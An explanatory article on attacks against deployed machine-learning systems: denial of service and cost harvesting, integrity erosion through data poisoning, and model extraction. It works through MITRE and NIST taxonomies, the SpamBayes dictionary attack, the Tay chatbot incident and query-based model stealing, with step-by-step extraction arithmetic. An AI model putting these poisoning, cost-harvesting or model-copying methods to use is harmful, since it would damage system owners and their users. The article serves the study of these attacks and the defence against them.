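# Denial of service, integrity erosion and model theft as attacks on deployed AI systems

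## What denial of service, integrity erosion and model theft mean

Denial of service, integrity erosion and model theft are attacks on deployed AI systems. A denial-of-service attack makes a system slow, unavailable or unaffordable for its legitimate users. In integrity erosion, an attacker uses hostile data to degrade the system's outputs until those users stop trusting it. In model theft, an attacker takes the model, either by training a copy on its answers or by stealing the file that holds it.

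All three attacks can affect the same system. Suppose a delivery company runs a language model on rented hardware. The model marks each customer message as urgent or not urgent and drafts a reply, and other firms pay to use it on their own messages. An attacker with an ordinary account could send requests that produce very long answers, which would keep the hardware busy, make real customers wait and leave the company to pay for the computation. If the company retrains the model every month on users' ratings of its replies, an attacker could instead submit thousands of false ratings. The next version would then be worse, and staff would start checking its work by hand. An attacker might also send a hundred thousand realistic messages, keep the answers and train a rival model on them. The company's own model would still work normally, so the company might not notice.

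### What the attacker can reach

Engineers train such a model with an algorithm that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Inference is the use of the trained weights on new inputs. Outsiders normally reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on the owner's machines.

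A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it generates them one at a time. Each new token needs another pass through the weights, so longer answers take more work, and the person asking has a good deal of influence over the length. If a normal reply in the delivery company's system runs to 200 tokens, a single line from an attacker may be enough to draw out 4,000, which takes roughly twenty times the work to generate and, at a flat price per token, costs twenty times as much.

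Before producing an output, the model gives every candidate a raw score, its logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities: candidate i, with logit z_i, gets

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all candidates. With a logit of 2 for "urgent" and 0 for "not urgent", the probabilities come out at 0.88 and 0.12. This matters for theft because an API that returns 0.88 gives a copyist more to work with than one that returns only the word "urgent". The number also shows how close the message lay to the border between the two labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accordingly treat the richness of the returned output as one of the things that vary in an attacker's access.

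Distillation is a standard technique for training one model on another's outputs. A developer has a large model (the teacher) answer many questions, then trains a smaller, cheaper one (the student) on the answers. The technique also works on a teacher the developer doesn't own. Adversarial distillation applies it to another developer's model without permission, as in the 2026 campaigns against frontier models. Researchers usually call the model under attack the victim and the copy the surrogate. Model extraction is a broader term that covers both training surrogates and trying to reconstruct the victim's actual parameters from its answers. Weight theft is obtaining the stored parameter file through an intruder, an insider or a leak, which requires no queries.

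Poisoning means inserting hostile data into what a model trains on, retrieves or remembers. The false ratings are an example. A doctored help page that the system looks up while answering also counts in this wide sense, although it doesn't change the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks at the training stage. They class the doctored page as indirect prompt injection, their term for attacks through outside material that a model takes in at runtime.

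A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. In the literature that Vassilev and colleagues survey, backdoor attacks are the only form of poisoning that needs control over both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the inputs at the time of use, to present it.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. An attacker with black-box access can send queries and read the answers, but knows little or nothing else about the system. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, which under NIST's definition includes the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Gray-box access falls in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and changes method to defeat it.

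Every attack on the delivery company's system began from black-box access, but an attacker who extracts a close copy of the model has white-box access to that copy. The attacker can study it and use it to prepare inputs that fool the original. Vassilev and colleagues therefore regard extraction as often a step towards other attacks.

### MITRE's definitions

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases, so definitions taken from it need a date. The wording discussed here is from July 2026.

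MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) separates tactics, which are an attacker's goals at different stages of an operation, from techniques, which are the means of achieving them. The sixteen tactics start with Reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, and end with Impact, which covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or to erode confidence in them. The catalogue links each technique to the tactic or tactics it serves.

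MITRE defines Denial of AI Service as flooding an AI system with requests to degrade it or shut it down. The definition also covers inputs that demand "heavy amounts of useless compute". MITRE reasons that AI systems often depend on large amounts of specialised computing, which makes them expensive bottlenecks that an attacker can overload.

In Cost Harvesting, an attacker pushes a victim's AI services beyond their normal operating capacity to raise the victim's bill. MITRE divides it by method. The attacker can send many queries that each need little computation, or a few very demanding ones, which may be harder to spot. If the target is an agent (a model that calls software tools and acts on the results), the attacker can induce needless tool calls or loops in which the agent keeps giving itself new tasks. MITRE distinguishes Cost Harvesting from resource hijacking, where attackers use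 the victim's computing power for their own purposes. In a wider sense, cost harvesting covers both, since the victim's bill looks much the same whether the attacker wastes the computation or benefits from it.

Denial of service and cost harvesting overlap more than their separate entries suggest. A flood of requests can cause either one, depending partly on how the victim has set up its hardware. If the number of machines is fixed, extra requests form a queue and customers wait. If the company's cloud account adds machines automatically when traffic rises, customers may notice little, but the company pays for the extra machines. If the company also caps its spending, the service refuses legitimate customers too once the attacker has used up the budget.

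MITRE defines Erode AI Model Integrity as the use of adversarial data to degrade a model's performance and so "to erode confidence in the system over time". A single wrong answer would hardly count. MITRE describes two harms: the victim spends time and money trying to repair the system, and people meanwhile do by hand the work it was meant to take over.

MITRE uses the name Extract AI Model for the technique of copying a model through its inference API. In MITRE's description, the attacker queries the victim model repeatedly, collects its outputs into a dataset, and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline that mimics the victim's behaviour. One motive MITRE gives is to avoid paying for each query.

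MITRE links Denial of AI Service, Cost Harvesting and Erode AI Model Integrity to the Impact tactic. Extract AI Model is under Exfiltration, the stage at which an attacker steals something. The resulting economic loss has its own entry under Impact, AI Intellectual Property Theft. Training Data Poisoning is under Persistence, the attacker's effort to keep a foothold, because the bad behaviour can remain in the trained model after the poisoned data is gone.

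The catalogue also labels each technique by maturity, so that users can tell emerging threats from established ones. In July 2026 it labelled Erode AI Model Integrity and Extract AI Model "Realized", Denial of AI Service "Demonstrated", and Cost Harvesting only "Feasible". The labels don't measure how much damage each attack does.

### NIST's attacker goals, and where the schemes disagree

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. They give four goals:

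- Availability breakdown, in which the attacker disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system.
- Integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the system misperform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker.
- Privacy compromise, in which the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information, including training data, weights or architecture.
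- Misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative model's outputs.

Misuse enablement is largely a separate subject, because the system keeps working and nobody steals the model. It overlaps with model theft because someone who can modify a stolen model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing requests, so its restrictions can't be relied on.

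The most visible disagreement with MITRE concerns model extraction, which NIST classifies under privacy. That is a strange word for the loss of a trade secret, but NIST explains that researchers on attacks against machine learning use "privacy" both for secrets about the model and for secrets about the people in its data. The usual term in traditional security is "confidentiality". The shared heading can mislead a defender who is choosing tools, because leakage of the model is a different loss from leakage of training data, in which an attacker learns whose records went into training or recovers their contents. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an algorithm's output can reveal about any one record, gives no guarantee against model extraction, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, because its purpose is to protect the data.

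NIST and MITRE also differ in emphasis when they define extraction. NIST's definition centres on information about the victim's architecture and parameters, while MITRE's centres on a working copy. A surrogate that answers just as the victim does but has a quite different architecture is clearly a successful extraction under MITRE's definition, but it fits NIST's less well.

Poisoning causes more trouble, because it can serve either of two NIST goals. Suppose the false ratings make the delivery company's model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues would call that an availability attack, on the ground that indiscriminate degradation effectively prevents people from using the model. If instead the ratings taught the model to mark one firm's complaints, and only those, as not urgent, they would call it an integrity violation. MITRE's vocabulary puts general degradation under integrity.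 (The split between integrity and availability is older than either scheme and goes back to research on spam filters and network monitors.)

"Integrity erosion" is MITRE's term, and NIST would class much of what it covers as availability breakdown. Both choices have some merit. A model that nobody can rely on is about as useful as one that is switched off, but it still answers promptly, so a monitor that checks only whether the service is running won't detect the problem.

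The NIST scheme excludes weight theft by intrusion because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies. MITRE includes it as Exfiltration via Cyber Means. The distinction may matter little to the owner, since someone else has the model either way, but the two kinds of theft require almost entirely different defences.

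### What defenders measure

Each impact needs its own measurements, and a system can look healthy on one set while it fails on another.

| Impact | What defenders measure | Sign of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service and cost harvesting | Latency (the time a request takes) and cost per request | Either one rises without a matching rise in useful work |
| Integrity erosion | Accuracy on a fixed test set, repeated over time | Accuracy falls from one version or month to the next |
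| Model extraction | A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity, per query or per dollar | A close copy for a small outlay |

A few slow requests can raise mean latency and cost without changing the median. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 requests need one second of computation each and the other ten need 100 seconds each. The median is one second, but the mean is 1.99 seconds. The ten slow requests have nearly doubled the computing bill compared with 1,000 one-second requests, and a defender who monitors only the median will miss the increase.

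Measuring accuracy on a fixed test set is a good way to detect general degradation. Vassilev and colleagues judge that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because the drop is large. By then the model is already damaged, so they note that many defences try to stop the poisoned data earlier. The same test rarely detects a backdoor, because a test set without the trigger never activates it. The test also has to run on the whole system, since testing the weights alone would not reveal a doctored help page.

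For a surrogate, two numbers are necessary. Write f(x) for the victim's answer to input x, g(x) for the surrogate's and y for the correct answer. Over a test set,

accuracy = the share of inputs for which g(x) = y

fidelity = the share of inputs for which g(x) = f(x)

Suppose the delivery company's model labels 90 of 100 test messages correctly. One surrogate matches it on 87 of those 90 and repeats 8 of its 10 mistakes, so its fidelity is 95%. Because there are only two labels, the surrogate is right on the 2 mistakes it doesn't repeat, and its accuracy is 89%. Another surrogate also gets 87 of the 90 right but repeats only 2 of the mistakes, so its fidelity is 89% and its accuracy is 95%. A thief who wants to sell a competing service would prefer the more accurate surrogate, but one who wants to rehearse attacks on the original needs the more faithful one. MITRE notes that a surrogate has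 to be close enough to the target for attacks to carry over.

Neither number is informative without the number of queries needed to reach it. Fidelity of 95% after a thousand queries is a serious weakness, but reaching the same fidelity with a billion queries may cost more than training a model from scratch. Owners can rarely take these measurements on a stolen copy because it is on someone else's machines. MITRE therefore recommends that defenders simulate the extraction and use the results to set rate limits, output restrictions and monitoring.

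## Spam filters, network monitors and a chatbot, 2004–2016

Researchers first studied these attacks on spam filters and on intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of a break-in. Spammers change their wording, and traffic on an office network varies with the hour and with the software people use, so a detector trained only once soon goes out of date. Engineers therefore retrained their detectors on recent mail or traffic, some of which came from spammers and intruders.

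Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compare the attacker's position to an append-only file permission, because the attacker can add to the training data by sending new data but can't change what is already stored. Learning theory usually assumes that future data will resemble the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, point out that a system that learns continuously relaxes this assumption so that it can adapt. An opponent may then be able to steer the adaptation, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

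A spammer could also exploit a filter without influencing its training. As Barreno and colleagues recount, John Graham-Cumming described such an attack at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. The spammer trains a second filter, which would now be called a surrogate, on feedback from the first, then uses the second to find words that will get spam past the first.

### The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

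Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Causative attacks influence what the system learns by adding data to its training set, while exploratory attacks gather information by probing the system or analysing it offline, without altering its training. An attack violates integrity if something malicious gets past the detector, and availability if the detector produces so many false positives and false negatives that it becomes useless. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on one message or a few to indiscriminate attacks, in which any error of the right kind will do.

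For a spam filter, the combinations look roughly like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Train the filter to accept one advertisement (targeted) or any spam at all (indiscriminate) | Train it to block one company's mail (targeted) or legitimate mail in general (indiscriminate) |
| Exploratory | Probe for a version of the advertisement that the filter accepts | Probe for messages that the filter already misclassifies |

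In this scheme, using bad training data to degrade a system's overall performance is a causative availability attack, and NIST kept that usage. Model extraction is closest to the exploratory attacks, because the attacker learns about the system without changing it.

Barreno and colleagues also proposed defences, which they called speculative. One was to limit how far new data can change the model. They noted that a model that gives less weight to new data is harder to manipulate but also learns less from honest data.

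### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested a causative availability attack on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. If the training set holds N_S spam and N_H legitimate messages, and the word w appears in N_S(w) and N_H(w) of them, the raw score is

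P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

The filter smooths these word scores and combines the most informative ones into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. The emails don't need to get past the filter. The victim correctly marks them as spam and retrains the filter, which then treats every ordinary word in them as a stronger sign of spam. Suppose a training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "meeting" appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its raw spam score is 0.09. After 101 dictionary emails, the word has appeared in 106 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. The same happens to thousands of other words.

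Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on a training set of 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. Their most effective practical word list contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. When 1% of the training messages were attack emails (101 messages), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary was longer but did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack barely affected how the filter classified spam, but users who turn the filter off or have to search the spam folder for lost mail still end up reading more spam.

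The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the emails were very long. In the Usenet version, 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so the attacker wrote about 86% of the text that the filter learned from. A limit on message length would probably have stopped this version, though perhaps not one with shorter emails.

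Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted version, in which the attacker guesses some of the words in one expected email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them. When the attacker sent 100 such emails to an inbox of 5,000 and had a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target email 32% of the time.

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new email affects the filter before allowing it into the training set. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail, trains the filter with and without the new email, and compares the errors. After five trials with fresh samples, the defender rejects the email if it made the filter significantly worse on average. In the experiment, RONI rejected every dictionary email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number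 of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

The separation is clean, but the test was small and favourable. One email among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000, so the tiny training sample accounts for part of the measured harm. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is not very wide, and Nelson and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the rule and tried to stay below the threshold. RONI also failed completely against the targeted attack, because its test messages came from old mail and the attack damages the classification of an email that has yet to arrive.

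A second defence recalculated the filter's two thresholds from the data, on the assumption that an attack that raises all scores leaves their order intact. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it classified almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

### Finding a boundary with yes-or-no queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had already worked out how much an exploratory attacker could learn by submitting any input and seeing only whether the classifier labeled it malicious. The classifier was linear, meaning it multiplied each feature of the input by a weight, added the results and labeled the input malicious if the total exceeded a threshold.

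Suppose the features are continuous quantities, such as the length of a message. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, and changes the flagged input into the accepted one, one feature at a time. At some step the answer flips, so the feature changed at that step must affect the classifier's decision. The attacker then finds the boundary along this feature by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

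The attacker can take the weight of this feature to be 1 (or −1), since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any answers. Next, the attacker changes this feature by one unit, moving back from the boundary, and from there runs a line search on each of the other features in turn. The line search makes larger and larger changes to a feature until the answer flips, then repeatedly halves the interval as before. The size of the feature's weight is 1 divided by the change needed to make up the one-unit gap, so a change of 4 units gives a weight of 1/4 and a change of half a unit gives a weight of 2. The direction of the change gives the sign.

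Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure recovers every weight to within any chosen relative error, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They wanted the weights to find the lowest-cost way past the classifier, which is to change the single feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The weights and one point on the boundary fully determine a linear classifier, so an attacker could use the same procedure to copy it. Later researchers used queries to copy models behind commercial prediction APIs.

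The method doesn't work on a filter that registers only whether a word is present, because a word can't be half present. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a word's presence can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For these filters they used a different algorithm, which starts from an accepted message and moves it closer to the spammer's preferred text as long as the filter still accepts it. In theory, the result needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise.

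Lowd and Meek tested this second algorithm on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half the time, it disguised the spam by changing at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. But it needed many queries, each of which meant sending an email to a test account. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median was 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. Lowd and Meek said that knowledge of the domain could reduce these numbers a lot. They left open whether what an attacker learned would still help against a filter that its owner retrains often.

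### How fast an attacker can move a detector

Frequent retraining may well hinder an attacker who is probing for the decision boundary, but it helps one who is poisoning the data. Kloft and Laskov calculated how much it helps against a very simple detector, which represents each network request as a point and keeps the mean of the points it has seen. The detector accepts a new point within distance r of the mean, raises an alarm for any point further away, and updates the mean with the points it accepts.

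The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the circle. The best strategy is to place each point on the edge, at distance r from the current mean and in the direction of that request. Each accepted point moves the mean, and therefore the edge, towards the request.

How far the mean moves depends on the detector's memory. If it keeps a fixed effective memory of n points, each new point has a weight of 1/n and moves the mean by r/n. After m points the shift is

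shift = r · m/n

If the detector instead averages all the data it has ever seen, starting with n honest points, the k-th attack point has a weight of only 1/(n + k). The steps get shorter, and they add up to

shift = r · [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+m)] ≈ r · ln(1 + m/n)

Solving for m gives n · (e^D − 1) points for a shift of D radii under full memory. With n = 1,000, a shift of 2 radii takes 2,000 points under fixed memory and about 6,400 under full memory. A shift of 5 radii takes 5,000 and about 147,000. Barreno and colleagues had already published the exponential result for full memory in 2006. Kloft and Laskov added the case of limited memory. They found that the choice of which old point to discard made little difference, and that the attacker's progress was linear in every version they examined.

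The drawback of full memory is that the detector adapts more and more slowly to changes in honest traffic. Suppose the traffic moves by half a radius, a small enough change for the detector to keep accepting it. A detector with a fixed memory of 1,000 points closes 90% of the gap after about 2,300 new points, however long it has been running. One that averages everything needs nine times as many new points as it has already seen, which is 9,000 if it has seen 1,000 and 9 million if it has seen a million. Until it catches up, its circle is in the wrong place, so it flags honest requests near one edge and accepts things it shouldn't near the other. If honest traffic moves completely outside the circle, neither detector will learn from it without help.

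There is a better protection if the attacker controls only part of the traffic. Suppose a fraction ν of the points are hostile and the honest ones stay centred where they were. Each hostile point pushes the mean outwards by r/n, and each honest point pulls it back, on average, by 1/n of its current displacement. The two forces balance when the displacement reaches

r · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore never expect to move the mean by more than about 0.053r, even with unlimited time. A shift of 2r would require two thirds of all traffic. The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points throughout the attack. Kloft and Laskov derived a similar limit without that assumption, for a detector that returns to a safe earlier state when false alarms become too frequent.

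They also tried the attack on recorded web traffic, with an attacker who knew the model exactly and controlled all the new data. The model started with 250 honest requests, and the attacker never needed to add more than 35% of that number in poisoned requests to get a real exploit accepted. Long memory gives little protection over such short distances, because ln(1.35) is 0.30, not much less than 0.35. The exponential growth in the number of poisoned requests needed matters only for exploits that look very different from normal traffic, and these did not.

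### Tay

The best-known public case was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which imitated a 19-year-old American. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), the company took it offline in less than 16 hours, after users had led it to post antisemitic conspiracy theories and praise of Hitler. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised on Friday 25 March.

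Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it post whatever a user dictated. According to a timeline that the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together from Twitter and the message board 4chan, 4chan users began discussing Tay at 11:00 on the Wednesday and provoked it for hours without much effect. At about 16:50 someone on Twitter found the function, and five minutes later instructions for using it were on 4chan. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

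It is much less clear whether Tay learned from this. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that Tay learned from the abuse and then produced it unprompted, and Microsoft had advertised a bot that grew smarter with conversation. Yet many of the worst examples in that article follow the "repeat after me" pattern. The security blog post *Repeat After Me*, from flyingpenguin, argues that users had simply found a backdoor, in the looser sense of a hidden command. Exploring Possibility Space, written without access to Tay's code, first called the episode poisoning but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no evidence that Tay later reused the dictated text.

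Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive replies. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that it also told a user that the Holocaust was made up. These replies show that Tay could produce offensive statements itself, but not that users had taught it to. Microsoft had built Tay from anonymised public data and comedians' writing, and a system that recombines phrases from a large body of text can produce a sentence like the one about Gervais without hostile training.

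MITRE's case study, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, describes Tay as a poisoned system that went on to repeat hateful language unprompted to innocent users. If that is right, this was a causative attack, and repairing Tay would have required finding the hostile messages and undoing their effect on the model. If Tay mostly repeated what users dictated, its training was irrelevant and removing one function would have fixed most of the problem. The best evidence of such learning would be a phrase that one user dictated and Tay later produced unprompted for another. Tay's logs would show whether that happened, but the public record of deleted tweets and screenshots, many of which came from the trolls themselves, is too poor to settle the question.

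## Copying models through prediction APIs, 2016–2020

Lowd and Meek's attacker received only yes-or-no answers. The machine-learning services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML were selling by 2016 returned much more information. A customer uploaded data, the company trained a model on it, and the customer then sent the model new inputs through an API. The API returned each label with a confidence value, the probability that the model assigned to that label. BigML reported this value to 5 decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. On Google and BigML, a model's owner could also charge other users for its predictions, so a free copy of the model was worth money.

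### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, treated each reply as an equation. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of the d features of an input x by a weight, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The same formula, turned round, is

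ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker already knows x and can calculate the left-hand side, called the log-odds, from the reply, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and b). After d + 1 queries, the attacker can solve for all of them if no equation follows from the others.

With two features, three queries are enough:

| Input | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
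|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

So b = 0.5 and w = (2, −1). For the input (3, 4), the attacker can calculate log-odds of 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 and a probability of 0.9241 without paying for a fourth query.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how many features it has, not on the size of its training set. This is a problem for a provider that trains models cheaply and expects to earn the money back from prediction fees. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, such an attack cost less than ten cents.

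With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker has to fit the parameters numerically, as in ordinary training. A model with c classes and d input features has c(d + 1) parameters, and in the experiments that many queries (260 on average) always produced a perfect match. Neural networks were harder to copy because the fitting procedure can settle on parameters that are only nearly right. A copy of one small network, with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, agreed with the original on 98.17% of test data after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

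Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack on Amazon's live service. By default, Amazon sorted each numeric feature into bins before passing it to the model, and it didn't publish the edges of the bins. The researchers found the edges by line search, since the returned probability changed whenever an input crossed one, and then solved the equations as before. Copying a model trained on census records took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, but the service handled their queries like any other customer's.

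A copied model can also reveal the original model's training data. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by sending it about 20,600 queries per person, or roughly 800,000 for the 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted an approximate copy with 41,216 queries, then used it to reconstruct all 40 faces on their own computer. The results looked the same as those from the original model.

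### Decision trees

Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees. A tree puts an input through a series of tests (is the income above 40,000? does the applicant own a home?) until it reaches an end point, or leaf, and returns the label and confidence value stored there. The output jumps from one leaf to the next, so there is no smooth formula to invert. But confidence values are so precise that few leaves share one, so Tramèr and colleagues used them to tell the leaves apart.

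Suppose a lender's decision tree returns "approve, 0.8731" for a homeowner with an income of 50,000. The attacker varies only the income and finds, by repeatedly halving the search range, that the output stays exactly the same only between 40,000 and 60,000. Changing only the home ownership also changes the output. The rule for this leaf must therefore be "homeowner, income between 40,000 and 60,000". Each new output belongs to another leaf, which the attacker explores the same way until no new outputs appear.

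If two leaves of a decision tree return the same label and confidence value, an attacker can't tell them apart and can miss the test that separates them. A tree built from a survey on how Americans like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct replies, and the copy agreed with it on only 86% of random inputs. BigML's service let an attacker avoid this problem because it accepted incomplete inputs. When the tree reached a test on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the value stored at that point. An attacker could start with an empty query, add one feature at a time and reconstruct the tree from the top down. For the steak survey, this took 4,013 queries and gave a perfect copy. For the largest tree, which had 318 leaves, it cut queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

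### Withholding the confidence values

The obvious remedy is to return only labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested it with a method called adaptive retraining. The attacker queries the victim model to label some random inputs and trains a copy on them. The attacker then finds the inputs the copy is least certain about, sends those to the victim model and trains the copy again.

| Victim | Average queries with confidence values | Average queries with labels only |
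|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | 827 (over 99% agreement) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

Withholding confidence values made copying 20 to 100 times as expensive, and the copies were slightly worse. For the neural networks, 108,200 queries would have cost $54 at Google's minimum price, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying would still save money over using the service honestly. That price would hardly deter someone who wanted to copy a fraud detector in order to evade it. The researchers didn't test decision trees with labels only, but the path-finding attack relies on confidence values to tell a tree's leaves apart.

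Rounding the probabilities is a milder defense, for customers who need confidence scores. Rounding to 4 or 5 decimal places did not slow equation-solving attacks. Rounding to 2 or 3 places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees more, because the attack tells leaves apart by their confidence values, and rounding makes more of those values identical. For most of the classification trees, rounding to 3 or 4 places severely weakened the attack.

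### From solving to imitation

These attacks worked on small models whose type the attacker knew or could guess. An attacker who doesn't know a model's architecture can't write down its equations, but can still train another model to behave like it.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) copied a model only to help them make adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to give the wrong answer. The usual way of finding such changes requires a model's weights. They could use the weights of the surrogate, which they called a substitute, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

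Their attacker received only labels and began with about a hundred images. Random noise was useless as a source of further queries, so they generated new ones from the surrogate itself. Write F_y(x) for the surrogate's score for the label y that the victim gave to image x. The next query is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y / ∂x)

which means that every pixel moves by a small fixed step λ in the direction that raises this score. The victim labels the new images, the attacker trains the surrogate again on the enlarged set, and the process repeats. Each round doubles the number of images, so that 100 of them become 6,400 after six rounds.

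Papernot and colleagues had the company MetaMind train a network to read handwritten digits. The network was about 95% accurate. Their surrogate, which started from 150 images, was only 81% accurate, but 84% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's network. When they started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67%, but 79% of the adversarial examples still worked. On traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy worked at least about as often as those from two surrogates with 71% accuracy. The attack changed the digits' brightness by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Papernot and colleagues judged that a person could still read them.

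Eight hundred queries to a digit classifier trained by Amazon were enough to build a surrogate model whose adversarial examples fooled the classifier 96% of the time. At the price Tramèr and colleagues recorded for Amazon, those queries would cost eight cents. The same number of queries gave a success rate of 89% against Google's service.

Adversarial examples calculated from a surrogate can fool a model more often than examples calculated from the model's own weights. Papernot and colleagues hardened a network by including adversarial examples in its training, with changes of up to 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.4. Examples calculated directly from the hardened network's weights fooled it 43% of the time, and examples calculated from a surrogate fooled it 71% of the time. In their explanation, this kind of hardening flattens the network's response close to its training images,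 which makes it harder to calculate from its weights which changes would fool it. The surrogate had not been hardened, so an attacker could still use it to find those changes. Hardening the network with larger changes, of up to 0.3, cut the surrogate's success rate to 10%.

### Knockoff Nets and the BERT services

A thief who wants to use or sell a copied model needs it to be more accurate than a copy used only to practise attacks, which may be wrong a third of the time. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, set out to copy large image classifiers without knowing their training data, their internals or even what their output classes meant. The thief collects the victim model's predictions on a set of images, then trains a network on the image-prediction pairs. The images could be almost anything. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the thief as sampling photographs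 from ImageNet, a large public collection, whatever the victim is for. The victims in the original experiments included classifiers of bird species, indoor scenes and scans of diabetic patients' eyes.

An attacker can copy a bird classifier using photographs of furniture, probably because they collect the whole list of probabilities and not only the top label. A classifier of 200 bird species returns 200 numbers for a picture of a sofa, and these depend on the same colours, textures and shapes that it uses to tell birds apart.

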